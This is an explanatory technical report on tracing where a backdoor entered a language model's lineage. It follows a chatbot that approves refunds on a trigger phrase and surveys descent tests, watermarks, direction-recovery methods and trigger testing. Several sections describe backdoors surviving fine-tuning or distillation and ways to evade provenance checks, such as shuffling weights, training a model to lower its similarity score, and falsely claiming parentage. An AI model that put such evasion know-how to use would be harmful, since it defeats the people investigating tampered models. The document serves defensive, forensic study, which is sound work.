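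Each extra control adds another chance of a small p-value by luck, so the test applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/10, the next smallest at most 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The test reports descent only if all ten p-values meet their thresholds.

This limits the risk of mistaking a chance difference in agreement for a real one, but a real difference can have causes other than descent. Two medical models trained on similar texts may agree with each other more than with general-purpose controls, even if neither descends from the other.

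With several candidate parents, the method picks the model that agrees most with the suspect and tests it against all the others, so it identifies at most one parent. If a merge resembled Alder and Birch equally, neither would stand out, and the test would probably report no parent.

Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on more than 600 Hugging Face models with up to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the parents it identified were correct (precision), and it found 80% to 90% of the true parents (recall). Using more prompts raised recall but lowered precision, because the test picked up weak similarities between unrelated models. When the team tested one suspected parent at a time, precision was close to 100%.

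Precision depended heavily on the choice of controls. With four controls picked at random, it was only 55% on a set of general-purpose models. It was below 10% on a more varied set that included medical and coding models, because four random controls rarely included a suitable one. The team also got about the same accuracy with 500 prompts as with 3,000 by selecting prompts on which the known models tended to disagree.

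### Comparing weights

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compare two models' weights without running either model. Most language models are a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the data passing through it. Inside a block, one grid of weights, W_in, expands the data, and another, W_out, returns it to its original size. The method, called centred residual signatures, works as follows:

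1. For each block, multiply the two grids to get M = W_out W_in. This is a square grid with *d* rows and *d* columns, where *d* is the width of the model.
2. Remove the part that trained models share. Training builds up a pattern along the diagonal of M whether or not two models are related. Subtracting the average diagonal value from each diagonal entry gives R = M − (tr(M)/*d*) I, where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal and I is the identity matrix.
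3. Write the numbers in R as one long list and scale it to length 1. This list, φ, is the block's signature.
4. Pair up the blocks of the two models to make their signatures as similar as possible, then average the similarity over all *n* pairs: score(A, B) = (1/*n*) Σ φᴬ · φᴮ.
5. Call the models related if the score is higher than any that the reference model gets with independently trained models of the same shape.

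For example, if M has rows (3, 1) and (2, 1), its diagonal averages 2, so R has rows (1, 1) and (2, −1). In tests on small language models, removing the shared part reduced the average similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

The score is 1 for identical models and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows results for models with about 30 million parameters.

| Relation to the reference model | Comparisons | Average score |
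|---|---|---|
| Quantised to 8 or 6 bits | 6 | 0.999 |
| Adapter merged into the weights | 3 | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned | 3 | 0.980 |
| Pruned by 30% to 70% | 9 | 0.937 |
| Distilled student | 3 | 0.002 |
| Trained independently | 21 | 0.003 |

The lowest score for any related model was 0.855 and the highest for any unrelated one was 0.004, so the method separated the two groups perfectly. But the comparisons used only three reference models, all much smaller than the ones people normally use.

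The method also worked on a few larger public models. Two fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2 scored above 0.99 against the original. CodeLlama, which Meta had trained much further on programming, scored 0.336. Seven independently trained models with the same architecture scored no more than 0.0004.

In a separate test on very small networks, Thakur and Khoury averaged the weights of two models, and the score rose with the share that came from the reference model. The parcel company could therefore compare its downloaded model with Alder and with Birch, and a score near zero for either would cast doubt on the stranger's account. The method can compare only models with the same number of blocks and the same width, so this would work only if all three models matched in both.

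### Why weight tests miss distillation

The distilled students scored no higher than unrelated models because they had started from new random weights and learned only from their teachers' outputs. A weight test can't detect this kind of descent. But De Muri and colleagues showed that distillation can sometimes pass a backdoor to a student, so a score near zero doesn't rule out a possible teacher as the source of a backdoor.

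If the student started from the same base model as its teacher, a weight test would show that they are related because they share that base. The result would be the same if no distillation had taken place.

Tests on outputs have a better chance of detecting distillation. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) found that the text of distilled models still had detectable characteristics. But the signal can be faint. In Thakur and Khoury's experiment, student models matched their teachers' most likely next token 79% of the time, only 1.4 percentage points more than independently trained models did.

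*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by the companies Cisco and VAIL, compared the two approaches on NVIDIA's Nemotron models. According to the models' documentation, some started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen models, some from Meta's Llama and some from NVIDIA's own models. For each Nemotron model, the team found the most similar models in a catalogue and counted how many were Qwen.

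| Starting weights | Qwen share of similar models, by weights | Qwen share of similar models, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

The models with NVIDIA's own weights behaved more like Qwen than expected, but their weights were not more similar to Qwen's than expected. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which might explain the difference. But this group had only nine models in one catalogue and ten in the other, and Chang and colleagues could not rule out chance or differences between the catalogues.

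A match in behaviour therefore has several possible explanations, including inherited weights, distillation and similar training data. *DistDNA* (2026), which describes another test based on responses, warns that similar responses alone can't establish that weights were copied or that the models share ancestry. It adds that the risk of a false accusation is greatest when the true source is missing from the models being compared.

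### Searching among 1.8 million models

A test that works well on one pair of models can produce many false matches when an investigator uses it to search a whole site. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tried the black-box test of Nikolić and colleagues on 176 models from 16 families. The test found 146 of 160 true links between a family's root model and its descendants, and wrongly reported a link in one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. Its recall was 91.25% and its precision 99.32%.

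If the parcel company compared its chatbot with all 1.8 million models in Chen and colleagues' survey of Hugging Face, an error rate of one in 2,400 would produce about 750 false matches. Even if the test also found the true root, only about one match in 750 would be correct. Precision is so much lower here because the evaluation had one true link for every 15 unrelated pairs, while a search of the whole site might have one for every 1.8 million.

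The figure of 750 is a rough upper estimate, because the investigator could rule out most candidates before testing them. Fine-tuning, quantising and averaging weights normally leave a model's architecture unchanged, so a parent with a different number of blocks is unlikely. A model that first appeared after the suspect can't be its parent. If the company tested only the 25,184 models at the root of a declared family, it could expect about ten false matches, but it would miss a parent whose relatives were all undeclared.

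The error rate is also uncertain, because a single error in 2,400 comparisons is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 95,000 to 1 in 430. For 1.8 million models, that means about 20 to 4,200 false matches. Even this range may be too narrow, because the 2,400 pairs were not independent. They involved only 16 root models, and each descendant was compared with the 15 it did not descend from.

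No one has yet shown that weight tests can do better at this scale. With *n* independent models for comparison, the lowest false-alarm rate that Thakur and Khoury's method can guarantee is 1/(*n* + 1), or one in eight for Llama 2, which had seven. The actual rate may be far lower, since the unrelated models scored so close to zero, but demonstrating a rate of one in a million would take a much larger experiment.

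The chatbot's siblings might also pass a test of relatedness, because they are related to it, but the chatbot can't have descended from them. In a family like that of Qwen1.5-0.5B, there could be more than 30,000 siblings.

Narrowing the search also reduces the work required. Giving 3,000 prompts to each of 1.8 million models would take about 5.4 billion answers, although the investigator could store most of them for later cases. *modelDNA* instead reads a sample of the weights. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the sample is about 100 to 300 megabytes, while the full weights usually take up about 14 gigabytes.

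Cisco offers a free, open-source tool called Model Provenance Kit that compares a suspect model with about 150 well-known base models. According to Cisco, the tool first compares the models' architectures. If that comparison is inconclusive, it combines five measurements of the weights, such as how the model represents tokens in relation to one another. It ignores similarities in how models divide text into tokens, because unrelated models often use the same tokenizer.

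Cisco reports four errors on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated. The benchmark is too small to show how the tool would perform on millions of pairs, but the tool can be less accurate if it compares each suspect model with only 150 candidates. However, the candidate list covers base models, so it could miss the source if the refund phrase entered at an obscure fine-tune.

*LiteGuard* (2026), which describes a similar test, recommends treating a match as a reason to investigate further with new prompts and other kinds of evidence. An investigator could use a quick output test to shorten the list, then compare weights for the models that remain. Two tests are much better than one if they make different mistakes, but the benefit is smaller if both tend to falsely match the same unrelated models.

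### When heavy changes hide the parent

A descent test can also fail because someone has changed the model too much. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduced LineagePrint, which tries to identify an image generator from a small set of its pictures. The method converts each picture into a list of numbers, keeps the combinations of numbers that best distinguish known generators, averages them over the set, and looks for the known generator with the closest average.

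In a family tree of Stable Diffusion models, LineagePrint traced lightly modified descendants and merges to the correct base in 551 of 576 sets of pictures. For models heavily fine-tuned towards a particular style, such as anime, it succeeded in only 1 of 360 sets. Those 360 sets came from just five models, so it isn't clear how much fine-tuning a model can undergo before the method fails.

Small technical changes could also mislead LineagePrint. An image generator's decoder turns its internal numbers into a picture. When the researchers gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 the decoder from version 2.1, LineagePrint attributed all 24 sets to version 2.1. Changing the picture size could have a similar effect. An investigator would therefore need to know which decoder and picture size the suspect used.

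The method detected more than a shared architecture. Playground v2 has the same architecture as SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model, but its developers trained it from scratch. Playground v2's pictures were about as different from those of the SDXL family as from those of older Stable Diffusion models.

An investigator who can query a suspect model has more options than one who has only its pictures. In *Identifying Provenance of Generative Text-to-Image Models*, Ha, Ding and colleagues give the suspect model detailed prompts and compare its pictures with those of known base models. They report high accuracy even after someone has edited the pictures or slightly altered the model's weights.

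CodeLlama's score of 0.336 suggests that weights can still show a relationship after a lot of further training. Changes to a model's structure are harder to handle. Cisco attributes all four of its tool's errors to extreme changes, including distilling a 12-layer model into one with 4 layers and half the width, and rebuilding a model's entire vocabulary for a specialised field.

A model can lose the traces of its parent and still have its parent's backdoor. The traces and the backdoor depend on different features of the model, and an attacker can design a backdoor to survive fine-tuning.

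### Deliberate disguise

Someone trying to hide a model's parentage can rearrange its weights without changing what it does. Each block contains thousands of hidden units, whose order is arbitrary. Shuffling them leaves the outputs the same but makes a position-by-position comparison of the weights almost useless. When Thakur and Khoury shuffled fine-tuned versions of four well-known models, this kind of comparison lost more than 93% of its signal.

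Their own score didn't change. Each number in M is a sum over all the hidden units, so reordering the units doesn't change it. Doubling the weights that lead into a unit and halving the weights that lead out of it also has no effect on M. These changes shouldn't affect black-box tests either, since the model's outputs stay the same.

Besides shuffling, an attacker who knows the method could train a model to lower its own score. Thakur and Khoury did this with a small network, training it to otherwise behave as before. Reducing the score to the level of an unrelated model increased the network's error by only 1.5%. They didn't try this on a large language model. Nikolić and colleagues assumed that nobody was trying to evade their test, but note that an attacker might alter a model's outputs to make it less similar to its parent.

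An attacker might also make a false claim about how two models are related. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, consider someone who falsely claims to have made the parent of another person's model. In their example, the false parent is a close relative of that model, such as its grandparent, so a test of relatedness would seem to confirm the claim. The person who planted the refund phrase could use the same trick to lead investigators to the wrong model in the same family.

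One method tests whether a child model descends from a supposed parent by building a third model from the difference between their weights. It then checks whether the knowledge retained in the child and the knowledge represented by the third model add up to the parent's knowledge. This requires the parent's initial weights from before its training, and the method assumes that a trusted platform has kept them. Few investigators will have such a record for a model from a public hub.

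### Watermarks

Developers can make descent easier to prove by adding a watermark, a hidden mark they can check for later. In *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026), each contributor to a model adds their own watermark. A contributor's secret key selects groups of weights and assigns each weight a plus or minus sign. A group represents a 1 if its signed weights add up to a positive number, and a 0 otherwise. The contributor makes small changes to the weights until the groups encode a chosen 32-bit message.

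Anyone with that key can later read the message without the original model or the other contributors' keys. Zhang and colleagues tested this on three language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Four contributors' messages remained fully readable after up to three rounds of fine-tuning. They also survived quantisation to 8 bits and the removal of 40% of the weights. After quantisation to 4 bits, more than 90% of each message was still correct.

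The check accepts a message if at least 24 of its 32 bits are right. In 200 trials with invalid keys, it accepted one message. This is roughly what chance would produce: if the bits from an invalid key were like coin tosses, about 0.35% of invalid keys would pass, or 0.7 in 200. Checking the keys of 1,000 contributors could therefore give three to five false matches. A longer message should make false matches much rarer, and the researchers found that a 512-bit message was still readable.

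If Alder's developer had added a watermark, the parcel company could ask the developer to look for it in the downloaded model. A clear match would support the stranger's claim that Alder was one of the parents. Finding no match would be weaker evidence, because Zhang and colleagues did not test whether their watermarks survive merging. The watermarks also don't show the order in which people worked on a model.

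A watermark in the weights won't pass to a student that starts from new weights, so detecting distillation requires a mark in the teacher's outputs. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that existing methods often depend on such marks. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) slightly change the teacher's choice of words, using a separate model to help find the choices that will be easiest to detect in a student trained on the text. In tests on mathematics, conversation and programming, this gave stronger detection than earlier methods with little loss of quality.

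Developers have to add either kind of watermark before they release a model or its outputs, so watermarks can't help trace models already released without them. An attacker also has no reason to watermark a backdoored model, although the model might still contain watermarks from the honest developers whose work the attacker used.

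## Recovering the direction and order of model derivation

Finding that two models are related doesn't show which came first. Suppose Alder, one of the models behind the parcel company's chatbot, closely resembles another public model called Elm, and both respond to the refund phrase. If Alder is a fine-tuned version of Elm, the backdoor may have entered at Elm or one of Elm's ancestors, and the search must continue there. If Elm is instead a fine-tuned version of Alder, Elm inherited the backdoor, and the company can leave it out of the candidate set.

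Similarity scores like Thakur and Khoury's can't show which of two models was derived from the other, because they are the same in both directions. Even a complete map of the links between models doesn't determine the order of derivation. If seven models form a tree and each has at most one parent, any of the seven could be the root, so there are seven possible histories. Once the investigator knows the root, the direction of every link is determined, because each must point away from it.

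### Upload dates

The date a model appeared online is the simplest evidence of which model came first. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) examined more than 400,000 documented relationships on Hugging Face and found that the parent had the earlier date in 99.73% of them.

That still leaves about a thousand exceptions, and an attacker could easily create another by uploading a backdoored child before its parent. Dates also can't show whether two models are directly linked, since an older sibling appears before a younger one without being its parent.

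### MoTHer

In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) tried to reconstruct whole families of models from weights alone. Their method, MoTHer, uses the distance between two models' weights to decide which models are linked. In a test family of 21 models, this distance correlated at 0.99 with the number of links separating two models.

To find the direction of a link, MoTHer measures how many extreme values the weights contain. The measure is kurtosis, which for weights *w* with average μ is

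kurtosis = average of (*w* − μ)⁴ / (average of (*w* − μ)²)²

Kurtosis is higher when a few weights lie far from the rest. Ten weights consisting of five 1s and five −1s have a kurtosis of 1, while eight 0s, a 3 and a −3 have a kurtosis of 5. The researchers found that kurtosis rises while a model learns from broad, general data and falls while it specialises in a narrower task. A parent should therefore have a higher kurtosis than its specialised child. The rule is reversed for general training, so the investigator has to know which kind of training took place.

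MoTHer then looks for the tree that joins all the models with the lowest total score. Each arrow's score is the distance between the two models it connects, plus a penalty if kurtosis suggests that the arrow points the wrong way. Suppose three models, P, Q and R, are related by specialisation. The distance is 2 between P and Q, 2 between Q and R, and 3 between P and R. P has the highest kurtosis and R the lowest, and the penalty is 0.5.

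| Possible history | Distance | Penalties | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| P → Q → R | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Q → P and Q → R | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| R → Q → P | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Distance alone doesn't distinguish between these histories, but with the penalties added, P → Q → R has the lowest total weight. For larger families, the standard Chu–Liu/Edmonds algorithm finds the directed tree with the lowest total weight without trying every possibility.

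MoTHer worked well on families that the researchers had made themselves from image classifiers. It recovered 94% of the links, with the right direction, in five families of 21 fully fine-tuned models, and 79% in a family of 121 models spanning five generations. It also recovered all but one link among five early versions of Stable Diffusion. For those versions the researchers had to reverse the kurtosis rule, because each round of training had made the model more general.

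Real families on Hugging Face were much harder. In the later atlas study, Horwitz and colleagues found that MoTHer recovered only 33% of the links in a family based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 19% for Llama-3.2-1B and 51% for Stable Diffusion 2. One problem was that many people re-upload a popular model unchanged. The copy is exactly as far from every other model as the original is, so distance can't show which of the two is the parent. Quantised copies cause almost the same problem.

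The researchers replaced MoTHer with a method that uses upload dates and several rules about how people publish models. It assumes that exact copies and quantised models have no children, which is true of 99.41% of quantised models with documented relationships. A developer might save several versions during one training run, each derived from the one before, or make several versions from the same parent with different settings. The distances between the models' weights look similar in both cases, so the method also compares upload dates. It treats models with similar weights as a sequence if their upload dates are close together, and as siblings otherwise.

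The new method recovered 79% to 85% of the links in the three families. Without the rule about quantised models, its accuracy in the Llama family fell from 80% to 37%. If errors were independent, a three-link history would be entirely correct only about half the time at 80% accuracy per link.

### Witness Overlap

In September 2026 Li and colleagues introduced Witness Overlap, which uses a third model from the same family as a "witness" to find the direction of a link between two models. The method treats each model's weights as a point in space and the change from parent to child, called an update, as an arrow. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

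Two developers who fine-tune the same parent model for different purposes usually change its weights in nearly perpendicular directions. If the two changes are also the same size, the three models form a triangle with an angle of about 90° at the parent (cosine 0) and about 45° at each child (cosine 0.71). To decide which of two linked models is the parent, the method computes the cosine of the angle at each and labels the model with the lower cosine as the parent.

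In general, let ρ be the cosine between the two children's updates, and let λ be the size of one child's update divided by the size of its sibling's. From the parent, the cosine is ρ. From the child, one arrow leads back to the parent and the other to the sibling, and the cosine between them is

(λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ)

With λ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the child's value is 0.9/√1.8, or 0.67, and the parent's is 0.1, so the rule correctly picks the parent. With λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, the child's value is 0 and the parent's is still 0.1, so the rule wrongly picks the child. As long as the two updates don't lie along the same line, the rule works exactly when ρ is less than half of λ.

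The rule is therefore most likely to fail when a child has changed very little from its parent, as could happen with light fine-tuning that does little except plant a backdoor. An investigator can check for this risk in advance, because the distance between the two models is the size of the child's update, whichever is the child. If the witness is many times further away than that, another witness may be a better choice.

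Li and colleagues tested the method on 176 language models in 16 families. With one witness, it found the right direction in 95.3% of 1,542 comparisons, while MoTHer's kurtosis rule was right 74.4% of the time. Averaging the results from all available witnesses raised accuracy to 99.4%. Typical updates were close to the right-angled case, with a median ρ of 0.0006 and a median λ of 1.

In all 73 errors, ρ was more than half of λ. Almost half were in the family of one small model, SmolLM2-135M. Many of those involved a fine-tune whose update was thousands of times smaller than the witnesses' updates. Other errors involved models with almost identical updates, including three versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B trained on people's preferences between answers.

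The labels used to score the method came from model cards and repository descriptions. Each family consisted of one base model and models recorded as its direct descendants. The 95.3% figure therefore mostly measures how well the method tells a base model from a fine-tune, and an investigator may already know which is which. Some recorded links may also skip a generation. When Horwitz and colleagues developed MoTHer, they found that model cards often named the root of a family instead of the direct parent.

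In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned each of five base models three times in a row, and their method recovered the order of the fine-tunes in all five cases. For each fine-tuned model, they measured the cosine between the direction to the base and the direction to each of the other two fine-tuned models, then averaged the two cosines. If the three updates were the same size and at right angles to one another, the averages would be 0 for the earliest model, 0.35 for the next and 0.70 for the latest. The average rises with each fine-tune because more of the other models lie in the general direction of the base. The method works only if the base model is already known.

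The direction test also assumes that the two models are parent and child. If they were siblings, it would still label one of them as the parent. Siblings should both have a high cosine, like the two 45° corners of the triangle, and Li and colleagues used this to distinguish sibling pairs from parent-child pairs. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for the two kinds of pair, was 82.4%. An investigator who relied on this method would sometimes test siblings that could not be the origin, or leave out a real parent.

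### TRACE

MoTHer and Witness Overlap need the models' weights, but many models are available only through an online service. In November 2026 Ogawa and colleagues introduced TRACE, which needs only grey-box access. The investigator submits a question and an answer, and the service returns the probability that the model assigned to each answer token.

Fine-tuning on a task makes a model assign higher probabilities to the answers in its training examples. A child usually inherits much of this increase and then gains another from its own training. For a possible parent *f* and child *m*, TRACE calculates how much the average log-probability changes from *f* to *m* on each task. There are four possible relationships:

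1. If *f* is the parent, the probability should rise for only one task, the one used to make *m*.
2. If *f* is a more distant ancestor, it should rise for at least two tasks.
3. If *f* is a descendant of *m*, it should fall for at least one task.
4. If *f* is on a different branch, it should rise for at least one task and fall for at least one other.

The score combines these patterns:

score(*f* → *m*) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δₘᵢₙ|)

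Here δ₁ is the largest change for any task, δ₂ the second largest and δₘᵢₙ the lowest, which may be negative. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on maths, then fine-tunes the result on translation. Other developers make a summarising model from the translation model and a report-writing model from the maths model. If each round of training raises the log-probability for its own task by 0.5 and affects nothing else, the scores for the translation model's possible parents are as follows.

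| Possible parent | Maths | Translation | Summarising | Reports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths model (the parent) | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Base model (an earlier ancestor) | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Summarising model (a descendant) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Report-writing model (another branch) | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The main version of the method, TRACE-Edge, scores every pair of models in both directions and finds the directed tree with the highest total score. Ogawa and colleagues tested it on 25 families they had made themselves, each with seven or nine models. It found the right parent for 74% of the models when they used the original training examples, and for 56% when they used new examples of the same tasks. Guessing that every model came directly from the root would have been right for 32%.

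Accuracy fell because new examples revealed much less about a model's earlier training. Tests with the original examples correctly showed that a model had inherited an ancestor's task in 92% of cases, compared with only 46% for new examples. With new examples, TRACE-Edge found only 23% of parents in the families based on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than it would have found by always guessing the root. Someone investigating a backdoor will rarely have the original training examples, so the results with new examples are more relevant.

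Ogawa and colleagues also linked the models by weight distance, which recovered every link in every family but not its direction. They gave TRACE the correct root, so a fair comparison would give the weight-based method the root too. That would have fixed all the directions, so an investigator with the weights and the root could have reconstructed these families perfectly. TRACE is therefore mainly useful when the weights aren't available.

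### What each method assumes

The methods rely on different information, and most of them assume a simpler history than an investigator is likely to face.

| | MoTHer | Atlas method | Witness Overlap | TRACE-Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Weights | Weights and upload dates | Weights | Token probabilities and examples of every training task |
| Known root | Not needed, but the type of training is | Not needed | Needed only to order a chain | Needed, or estimated with less accuracy |
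| Missing models | Not inferred | Not inferred | Not inferred | Assumes there are none |
| Merges | Only a small separate test | Uses parents named on model cards | Places a merge after its base but doesn't find its parents | Excluded |
| Largest family tested | 121 models in the original study, thousands in the atlas study | Thousands of models | 15 models | 9 models |

When the root is unknown, TRACE can estimate it as the model whose probabilities vary least across tasks. With new examples, this estimate was correct for 15 of the 25 families, and the share of parents that TRACE-Edge identified fell from 56% to 48%.

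### Models with several parents

A method that builds a tree gives each model one parent, so it can't represent the stranger's merge of Alder and Birch. The atlas method handles merges by reading the parents from the model card, where popular merging tools usually list them. But these lists can be wrong, as with the apparent copy of BAHAMUTH whose card listed 65 grandparents instead of its parent.

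*modelDNA* describes a tool that can check a declared merge and estimate how much each parent contributed. It can do this because most merging methods produce something close to a weighted average. For example, suppose Alder and Birch are fine-tunes of the same base, and look at just two of their weights.

| Model | Weights | Difference from the base |
|---|---|---|
| Base | (10, 10) | (0, 0) |
| Alder | (12, 10) | (2, 0) |
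| Birch | (10, 14) | (0, 4) |
| Downloaded model | (10.6, 12.8) | (0.6, 2.8) |

The downloaded model's differences from the base are 30% of Alder's plus 70% of Birch's, so those are the proportions of the merge. Without subtracting the base, small errors could greatly change the estimated proportions, because two fine-tunes of the same model are so similar. A real calculation uses about half a million sampled weights for each type of layer.

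The proportions also give a clue to direction. Rearranging the same equation would make Alder equal to about 333% of the downloaded model minus 233% of Birch. An ordinary average has no negative proportions, so the downloaded model is much more likely to be the merge. This isn't conclusive, because some people subtract one model's changes from another.

*modelDNA* tested the tool on merges with published recipes. The recipe for Monarch-7B combined three parents in proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, and the tool estimated 37%, 35% and 29%. For another merge, it recovered how the proportions changed from layer to layer. But it labelled Monarch-7B "ambiguous", because the merging method had randomly dropped some of the parents' changes. The three-parent explanation reduced the unexplained difference by only 22% compared with the best single parent, and the tool requires 30%. An ordinary fine-tune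 can reach about 25% when the tool adds an irrelevant second parent, so a lower threshold would mislabel some fine-tunes as merges.

The investigator has to supply the list of possible parents, and the result can be misleading if the list omits a real parent. AlphaMonarch-7B is a fine-tune of Monarch-7B. When Monarch-7B was on the list, the tool correctly gave it a share of 100%. When the list contained earlier ancestors but not Monarch-7B, the tool gave one grandparent a share of 44%. It did not classify AlphaMonarch-7B as a merge, but someone who looked only at the shares could easily have thought they showed how much each model contributed to one.

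Other methods can help build the list of possible parents. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses only a model's outputs. It compares the suspect model with every candidate and checks whether the closest one is closer than chance would explain. If so, it adds that candidate to the list and repeats the check on the rest. When 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the list contained both in 96% of cases and averaged 2.1 models.

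Those tests used a parent and a grandparent, not the two parents of a merge, and the list doesn't show which one is the parent. The other 48 candidates were unrelated to the suspect. In a real search, siblings might also be close enough to join the list, and the investigator would need a direction test to remove them.

*FNF* (2026) compares patterns of activity inside models, and it linked one merged model, EvoLLM-JP-7B, to all three of its parents. *MoTHer* also reports a small experiment on fine-tuned averages of two unrelated image models. Comparing the weights identified both parents every time, but there were only three candidates.

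### Missing intermediate models

Every method in the table can link only the models it is given. Suppose someone fine-tuned a clean model, planted a backdoor in the result, and deleted the backdoored model after the chatbot's developer had used it. A reconstructed history would probably link the chatbot directly to the clean model. An investigator relying on that history would stop at the chatbot and wrongly blame its developer.

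Deletions are common enough to matter. In the atlas study, Horwitz and colleagues found 33,870 models listed as sources for other models, and 1,612 of them were missing. The original release of Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone accounted for 3,038 broken references. The researchers could restore its place in the history because it was still listed as the source of its descendants, but they could not have detected a missing model this way if nobody had listed it.

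A hidden intermediate model can also reverse the result of Witness Overlap. Suppose a developer privately fine-tunes a base model, then derives two public models from the result. Both public models contain the private update, so their total updates from the base point partly in the same direction. If all three updates were the same size and at right angles to one another, the base and the two public models would form an equilateral triangle. The cosine would be 0.5 at every corner, and the method couldn't choose a parent. If the private update were larger than the other two, the method would wrongly pick a public model as the parent of the base.

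BgGPT and MamayLM, two fine-tunes of Gemma from the same institute, might be a real example. Their updates had a cosine similarity of 0.58, and Witness Overlap got the direction wrong for each model when it used the other as the witness. A shared private model could explain this, but so could similar training data. An unusually high cosine similarity between two models' updates is therefore a reason to ask their developer about intermediate versions.

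Shang and colleagues designed their lineage check to reject a grandparent presented as the parent, so it could help detect a missing generation. But rejecting the link wouldn't identify the missing model. In 2025 the atlas researchers described recovering intermediate models and multiple parents as largely unexplored. *modelDNA* has since made progress on merges, but it can't infer a parent that is missing from its list.

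An investigator may be able to rebuild a deleted model if several of its descendants were made with adapters. Horwitz and colleagues point to an earlier technique that reconstructs the original model's weights from such descendants. An adapter changes the weights in only a limited number of ways, so a few descendants can contain enough information to recover the weights they started from. The investigator could then test the reconstructed model directly for the backdoor.

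## Locating the training step that introduced the behaviour

Once an investigator knows how the models in a family descend from one another, they can find the origin by testing the models. How hard this is depends on whether the malicious part is code or learned behaviour and, if it is behaviour, whether anyone knows the trigger.

### Malicious code in the model file

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats code hidden in a model file as ordinary malware, for which scanners are the first line of defence. Once someone has found a malicious file, its hash identifies every exact copy. Hugging Face keeps each model in a git repository, so an investigator can also search the file's earlier revisions, as they would a package's, for the upload that added the code.

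This kind of code spreads less easily than a backdoor in the weights. Someone who fine-tunes a model loads its weights into memory, then saves the updated weights to a new file. The malicious code may run during loading, but the new file normally won't contain it. A clean scan of a fine-tuned model is therefore not evidence that its parent's file was clean.

There is little evidence on how common these files are. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a February 2024 disclosure of about 100 models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them. That figure covers only what researchers had found by then, so it doesn't show how many such files exist now. The false alarm and the two evasions that Kellas and colleagues documented show that scanners can flag safe files and miss malicious ones, but three cases are too few to establish how often.

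### When the trigger is known

The parcel company knows the phrase that makes its chatbot approve refunds, so it can easily test a model by sending it refund requests with and without the phrase. It needs both because some models misbehave even without the phrase. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models for testing detection methods. One 12-billion-parameter model complied with 79% of harmful requests when they contained the trigger and 45% when they didn't.

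Suppose the chatbot is the last of seven models, each fine-tuned from the one before. The company first tests model 4, which approves the refunds, so the origin is one of models 1 to 4. Model 2 behaves normally, which leaves models 3 and 4. Model 3 approves the refunds, so the backdoor entered when somebody trained model 3 from model 2. The company would have needed at most three tests wherever the backdoor had entered.

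A halving search relies on each model inheriting the backdoor from the one before it, but fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor so much that the company might need 42 requests to notice it. Even then, sending 42 requests with the trigger phrase and 42 without it to each of the chatbot's six ancestors takes only 504 requests, so the company may as well test them all. If models 3, 5 and 6 approved the refunds but model 4 didn't, the full results would show that something unusual had happened at model 4. With a halving search, the company would have tested model 4 first, ruled out model 3 without testing it, and concluded that the backdoor was introduced at model 5.

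The phrase the company knows may also be only a variant of the attacker's. Microsoft found that part of a trigger, sometimes a single token, was often enough to activate a backdoor. In one of Hughes and colleagues' models, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated a backdoor trained on various names for Joe Biden, up to 97% of the time. An ancestor that does not respond to the company's phrase might still respond to the original, so it is worth trying several similar phrases on each model.

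### Comparing a model with its parent

If nobody knows the trigger, the investigator needs a way to detect an unknown backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from the idea that the largest changes between a parent's weights and its child's correspond to the behaviour that the child learned. Their method has four steps:

1. Subtract the parent's weights from the child's. Do this for two grids of weights in each layer, and call each difference ΔW.
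2. Split ΔW into a sum of simple patterns, ΔW = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ, where σᵢ is the size of a pattern and uᵢ is the direction in which it pushes the model's internal activity. Keep the 20 largest patterns from each grid.
3. Run ordinary conversations through the child. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between that direction and the model's activity.
4. Flag any new input that falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

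False alarms become rarer as the ranges widen. If *n* ordinary inputs come from the same source, each is equally likely to produce the highest value for a given direction, so the chance that the latest one does is 1/*n*. The same is true of the lowest value. With *t* directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2*t*/*n*. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, which gives a rate of at most 0.26% after a million inputs.

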